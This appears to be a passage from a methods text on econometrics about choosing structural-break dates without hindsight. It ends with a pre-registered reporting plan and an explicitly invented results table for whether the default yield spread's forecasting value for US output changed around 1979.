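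They made one prediction that later data could test. In April 2023, they wrote that the Federal Reserve had probably made another such change in 2022, and that one should expect substantial negative effects on output and inflation in 2023 and 2024. Inflation fell, but output grew by nearly 3 percent in both years. If the tightening had lowered output by 4.4 percent, the economy would have grown by about 5 percent a year without it, which is hard to believe. One episode cannot refute an average over ten, but hindsight in choosing the date cannot explain this result.

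Data from other countries are available immediately. They are most useful when the event happened at different times in different countries, as the floating of the currency did in Canada and Britain, or in only one country. If the same relationship changed in late 1979 in countries whose central banks did not change policy, the Federal Reserve's announcement is probably not the explanation. Countries share many shocks, so data from several countries contain less information than data from the same number of independent countries would. If the estimation errors for seven countries have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the average of the seven estimates is only as precise as an average from 7/(1 + 6 × 0.5), or 1.75, independent countries.

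The remaining option is to report the result for every date, with critical values that allow for the search. Banerjee and colleagues propose this for DeLong and Summers's comparison of output before the Depression and after the war. It removes hindsight from the choice of date altogether but lowers the power of the test. Since it takes only computing time, analysts have little reason to omit it, even when they have a good historical date. Evidence from other countries is worth the extra work when the claim is about what an event caused. Analysts who claim that a method will forecast well in future eventually have to test it on new data.

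### A reporting plan for one long series

Suppose an analyst has annual US output growth from 1930 to 2025. The question is whether the default yield spread improves on the historical mean as a forecast, and whether its value changed with monetary policy in 1979. A plan could look like this:

1. Before computing any forecast, file a dated document that names the version of the data, the model, the benchmark and the measure of accuracy. List all earlier results on these data that the analyst has seen.
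2. Use an expanding window and start the evaluation sample in 1950, after 20 years of data. The main result is the average loss difference over all 76 forecasts.
3. Name one historical division, with its source and the expected direction of the change. Here it falls between 1979 and 1980. If the Federal Reserve has since prevented more of the slumps that the spread warns of, the spread should have become less useful.
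4. List the rival dates, which are October 1982 and February 1984. With three dates, each test has to use a level of 1.7 percent, or a critical t-statistic of 2.39.
5. Work out what the division can detect. If yearly loss differences have a standard deviation of 3, the difference between the averages of 30 earlier and 46 later forecasts has a standard error of 0.70. With a critical value of 2.39, the true difference would have to be about 2.3 for an 80 percent chance of detection.
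6. Plot the result for every possible split point and every possible division, with critical values that allow for each search.
7. Keep the extreme years in the main result, and show it again without 2020 and 2021.
8. Report every departure from the plan, with the reason.

The next table shows invented results for the three divisions. Positive loss differences favour the spread.

| First year after the division | Average before | Average after | Difference | t-statistic |
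|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.20 | −0.10 | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| 1983 | 1.00 | −0.04 | 1.04 | 1.49 |
| 1985 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.31 |

Over all 76 forecasts, the average advantage is 0.41, with a t-statistic of 1.2. The analyst would report that the spread may have helped a little, that this could be luck, and that the data do not establish a change at any of the three dates. Without a plan, the analyst could have reported only that the spread had a significant advantage from 1950 to 1979, with a t-statistic of 2.2, and no significant advantage afterwards. Readers would probably have concluded that the Federal Reserve's change of policy ended a useful relationship.
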